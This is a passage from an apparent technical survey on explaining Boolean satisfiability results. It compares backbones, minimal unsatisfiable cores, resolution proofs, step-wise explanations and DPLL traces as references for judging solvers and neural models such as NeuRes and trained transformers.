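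A total backbone has the opposite problem. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, use small formulas with exactly one solution, such as this one:

| Clause | Literals |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4) |
| 2 | (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x4) |
| 3 | (x1 ∨ ¬x3) |
| 4 | (x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4) |
| 5 | (x3 ∨ ¬x4) |
| 6 | (x3 ∨ x4) |

The only solution makes x1 and x3 true and x2 and x4 false, so the backbone is the whole solution and doesn't show where to start deducing it. Clauses 5 and 6 force x3 to be true, whatever x4 is. Clause 3 then makes x1 true, clauses 1 and 2 make x2 false, and clause 4 makes x4 false.

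We can recover some of this by computing a minimal set of clauses that forces each literal. In this formula, each literal has only one such set:

| Backbone literal | Clauses that force it |
| --- | --- |
| x3 | 5, 6 |
| x1 | 3, 5, 6 |
| ¬x4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| ¬x2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

The sizes suggest starting with x3, which is also the starting point that Kardeş and DeDeo consider most natural.

A list of forced literals also doesn't prove that a formula is satisfiable. If we add a pigeonhole formula with new variables to G, the clauses of G still force a, b, c and d to be false by the same valid steps, but the combined formula has no solution. A list of forced values should therefore come with a satisfying assignment. For G, two satisfying assignments and four short arguments certify the whole backbone. One assignment makes only e true and the other makes only f true, so neither variable is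 forced. The arguments show why a, b, c and d must be false.

### Different encodings, different references

Suppose at most one of four machines may run. The variables x1 to x4 state which machines are running. We can write this rule as six clauses, one for each pair, such as (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3). Or we can introduce an auxiliary variable t, which separates the first two machines from the last two, and use these six clauses instead:

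(¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4), (¬x1 ∨ t), (¬x2 ∨ t), (¬x3 ∨ ¬t), (¬x4 ∨ ¬t)

If machines 1 and 3 both have to run, the first version gives a minimal core with three clauses: (x1), (x3) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3). The second version gives one with four clauses: (x1), (x3), (¬x1 ∨ t) and (¬x3 ∨ ¬t). The variable t doesn't exist in the original problem. If machines 1 and 2 both have to run, both versions give a core with three clauses.

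Preprocessing can change a core even more. Many solvers eliminate a variable by resolving the clauses that contain it with those that contain its negation, and keeping only the results. In F, eliminating c replaces c4 and c5 with (¬a ∨ d). The table shows what happens as a solver eliminates more variables, leaving out c7:

| Eliminated | Remaining clauses | Sizes of the minimal cores |
| --- | --- | --- |
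| None | c1 to c6 | 3 and 4 |
| c | (a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b), (¬a ∨ d), (¬d) | 3 and 3 |
| c and d | (a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b), (¬a) | 3 and 2 |
| b, c and d | (a), (¬a) | 2 |

At first, M1 is the smallest core. After the first elimination, the two conflicts are symmetric, and the remaining clauses are those of K with d in place of c. After the second elimination, the conflict from M2 is smaller. After the third elimination, both conflicts have become the same pair of clauses.

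Backbones are more stable. Eliminating a variable doesn't affect which values the remaining variables can take, so the backbone literals on those variables stay the same. But some preprocessing steps remove solutions. In G, the variable e occurs only without negation, so a solver can safely set it to true. If the solver adds this choice to the formula as a unit clause, e joins the backbone, although the original formula doesn't force e to be true.

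The translation from words to logic can also change which constraints an explanation needs. *Step-Wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a puzzle about diners and pasta: "The person who ordered capellini is either Damon or Claudia." A reader concludes immediately that Angie didn't order capellini. The paper's automatic translation states only that somebody who ordered capellini is Damon or Claudia, so the conclusion also requires the general rule that only one person ordered each kind of pasta. A formal explanation would cite both the clue and this rule, although a reader needs only the clue.

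The best remedy for cores is to group the clauses by the constraint they came from. Both versions of the machine example then have the same core, which consists of the two requirements and the at-most-one rule. For backbones, it is enough to leave out auxiliary variables and avoid preprocessing that removes solutions. A study should also compute its reference from the exact formula given to the model, because a core from a preprocessed version may contain clauses that were not in the model's input.

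### How large a core can people follow?

The number of clauses in a minimal core limits how many assignments a reader would have to check, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. A minimal core always has more clauses than variables, so one with ten clauses has at most nine variables, and a patient reader could check all 512 assignments. With 20 clauses, there could be more than half a million. But if they saw only the clauses, most people would probably find a 20-clause chain of implications easier to follow than the nine-clause formula for three pigeons and two holes. WhyUnsat's scheduling explanation was readable despite the huge number of clauses behind it, because it listed constraints instead of clauses.

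There is little evidence about which explanations people find easy to understand. Bogaerts and colleagues mention that 80 researchers tried the pasta puzzle when they presented their tool at a conference, and only four solved it. That shows the puzzle is hard, but not which explanations would have helped. They also observed that in all the puzzles they encountered, people never needed to combine two clues to derive something new. This might suggest that readers prefer steps with few constraints, but it is an informal observation about one kind of puzzle. They assume in their measure of difficulty that smaller explanations are easier, and they leave what people find understandable to future work.

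Kardeş and DeDeo studied which facts count as reasons, using GPT-4o in place of human subjects. In about 32,000 runs, they gave it formulas with four variables and one solution and asked it to name the single variable that was the main reason for the solution. Random choice would pick any given variable 25% of the time. When a formula had a unit clause, GPT-4o named its variable 52% of the time. When two clauses together forced a variable, as clauses 5 and 6 do for x3, it named that variable 35% of the time. When it had assumed the wrong value for a variable and backtracked, it named that variable 36% of the time.

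If people behave the same way, what they accept as a reason depends partly on their own mistakes, and a reference computed from the formula alone cannot capture those. However, Kardeş and DeDeo stress that their results show only that the idea is testable and are not evidence about human performance. A useful experiment would give people minimal cores of different sizes, some correct and some with a clause missing, and measure how often they can tell them apart.

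### Proofs that a program can check

A core identifies the conflicting clauses but leaves out the argument. Three alternatives include more of it:

| Reference | Example | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution proof | On F, c1 and c2 give (b), and (b) and c3 give the empty clause | Check each resolution step |
| Step-wise explanation | On G, c3 gives ¬b, and ¬b and c2 give ¬a | Check that each new fact follows from the few facts and clauses cited |
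| Trace of an algorithm | On F, a must be true, then b, which violates c3, and there is no guess to undo | Check that the algorithm allows each step |

*Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) points out that verifying a predicted core can be as hard as solving the original formula. Its network, NeuRes, instead produces either a resolution proof or a satisfying assignment.

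NeuRes starts with a formula graph like NeuroSAT's. At each step, the network scores every pair of clauses that can be resolved, and a program resolves the highest-scoring pair and adds the result to the graph as a new node. One round of message passing then updates all the vectors. The network also proposes an assignment at every step, which the program checks. The run ends with the empty clause, a satisfying assignment or a timeout. Because the graph grows, NeuRes avoids the restriction that Chen and Yang identified in networks with a fixed graph.

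Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas with proofs from a solver and 8,000 satisfiable ones with assignments. On SR formulas with 40 variables, NeuRes produced a valid proof for 99.6% of the unsatisfiable formulas and a valid assignment for 96.8% of the satisfiable ones. NeuroSAT finds assignments for about 70% of the satisfiable formulas and produces no proofs. A classifier trained on NeuRes's vectors to predict satisfiability directly was right 91.7% of the time, while NeuRes produced a valid proof or assignment for 98.2% of the formulas overall.

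This also solves the problem with K. The pairs (k1, k2) and (k1, k4) must have the same score at first, but once the program resolves either pair, the new clause breaks the symmetry. The original clauses used in the finished proof form a core, and any valid proof counts as correct.

Requiring a model to match the solver's proof step by step would be a mistake, because shorter proofs would count as errors. During training, whenever NeuRes found a shorter proof than the solver's, the shorter one became the new target. This shortened 90% of the training proofs and cut their total length by 32%. When NeuRes carried out its five best steps at a time instead of one, its proofs on new formulas were about half as long as the solver's.

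NeuRes answers "UNSAT" only after deriving the empty clause, so the proof does produce the answer. However, the proof doesn't explain why the network chose those steps. Since NeuRes uses ordinary resolution, Haken's result also applies to it, and its proofs of large pigeonhole formulas would be impractically long. Even on random formulas with at most 40 variables, some proofs have hundreds of steps, which a program can check easily but a person would hardly want to read.

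### Explanations in small steps

Bogaerts and colleagues wanted explanations that people could read, including for satisfiable problems. Their method explains the backbone step by step:

1. For each fact not yet explained, add its negation to the constraints and the facts already explained, and extract a minimal core.
2. The rest of that core is a reason for the fact. Choose the reason with the lowest cost, which is roughly the number of facts and constraints in it, with a large penalty for each clue from the puzzle.
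3. Add every fact that follows from this reason, and repeat.

On G, this could produce the following sequence:

| Step | New fact | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ¬b | c3 |
| 2 | ¬d | c6 |
| 3 | ¬a | ¬b and c2 |
| 4 | ¬c | ¬d and c5 |

This explanation contains the same four literals as the backbone, but a reader can check each one without working out the rest. It uses ordinary core extraction, so it replaces one large core with several small ones. To explain F, we could end with c1, which contradicts step 3.

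They tested the method on eight puzzles from a book and on the pasta puzzle. The book puzzles took between 111 and 123 steps each, and the pasta puzzle took 82. On average, a step used fewer than two earlier facts, and no step combined two clues. Most steps only filled in the grid using general rules, such as the rule that each person has exactly one sauce. The hardest step they found used a clue, three earlier facts and several of these rules. To explain it in words, they resorted to a small proof by contradiction.

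The method has its own arbitrary choices. It picks the easiest step each time, which doesn't guarantee the easiest sequence overall, and its cores are minimal but not always the smallest possible. It was also slow, taking 15 minutes to a few hours per puzzle. In a colouring problem with interchangeable colours, there are no facts to explain until someone fixes a few colours. In a large random formula, even the first step might use a large share of the clauses. The method works best on problems people can solve by a chain of deductions, such as these puzzles.

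Bogaerts and colleagues' method could be used to evaluate models, although they didn't design it for that. A program could check whether each step in a model's argument follows from the facts and clauses the model cites, and whether any of those are unnecessary. The steps wouldn't need to be in the same order as the method's.

### Traces of a known algorithm

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) used the DPLL algorithm as the reference. DPLL is an older relative of CDCL. It guesses values, applies unit propagation and goes back to an earlier guess after a conflict, but unlike CDCL, it doesn't learn clauses. A trace is a written record of these steps.

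Pan and colleagues first designed by hand a transformer that carries out DPLL. It has seven layers and solves every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size by writing out the trace. In the worst case, a formula with 20 variables could take almost 42 million symbols, but those they tested took fewer than about 500. The transformer answered every test formula correctly. Since Pan and colleagues set its weights themselves, they know how it works, which makes it a good test case for explanation methods. A method that can't recover unit propagation from this transformer is unlikely to be reliable on a trained one.

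They then trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 traces and scored them both on correct answers and on traces in which DPLL allows every step. The model may guess and deduce in any order, so a trace that finds M1 in F and one that finds M2 would both count as correct under the second score.

The second score, the share of traces that were completely correct, was lower. Models tested on formulas in the same size range as in training gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time. But in the worst case, for formulas with 11 to 15 variables, 99.8% of the answers were right and only 86.1% of the traces were completely correct. Roughly one trace in seven therefore contained an invalid step, which a score based only on answers would not show.

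Pan and colleagues conclude that the models very likely learned a logical procedure that works for formulas of the sizes seen in training. Their test pairs support this, since the satisfiable and UNSAT formulas in each pair differ in a single literal. But performance dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. A model that had learned DPLL for formulas of any size would still apply it to these larger ones.

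An algorithm's trace is a stricter reference than a core, but it is fair only if the model was supposed to use that algorithm. NeuroSAT's local search would fail a DPLL check at every step, even on formulas it solves. Like a resolution proof, the trace for a hard formula can be exponentially long. A valid trace agrees with the algorithm's rules, but that doesn't prove the transformer relied on the steps it wrote.
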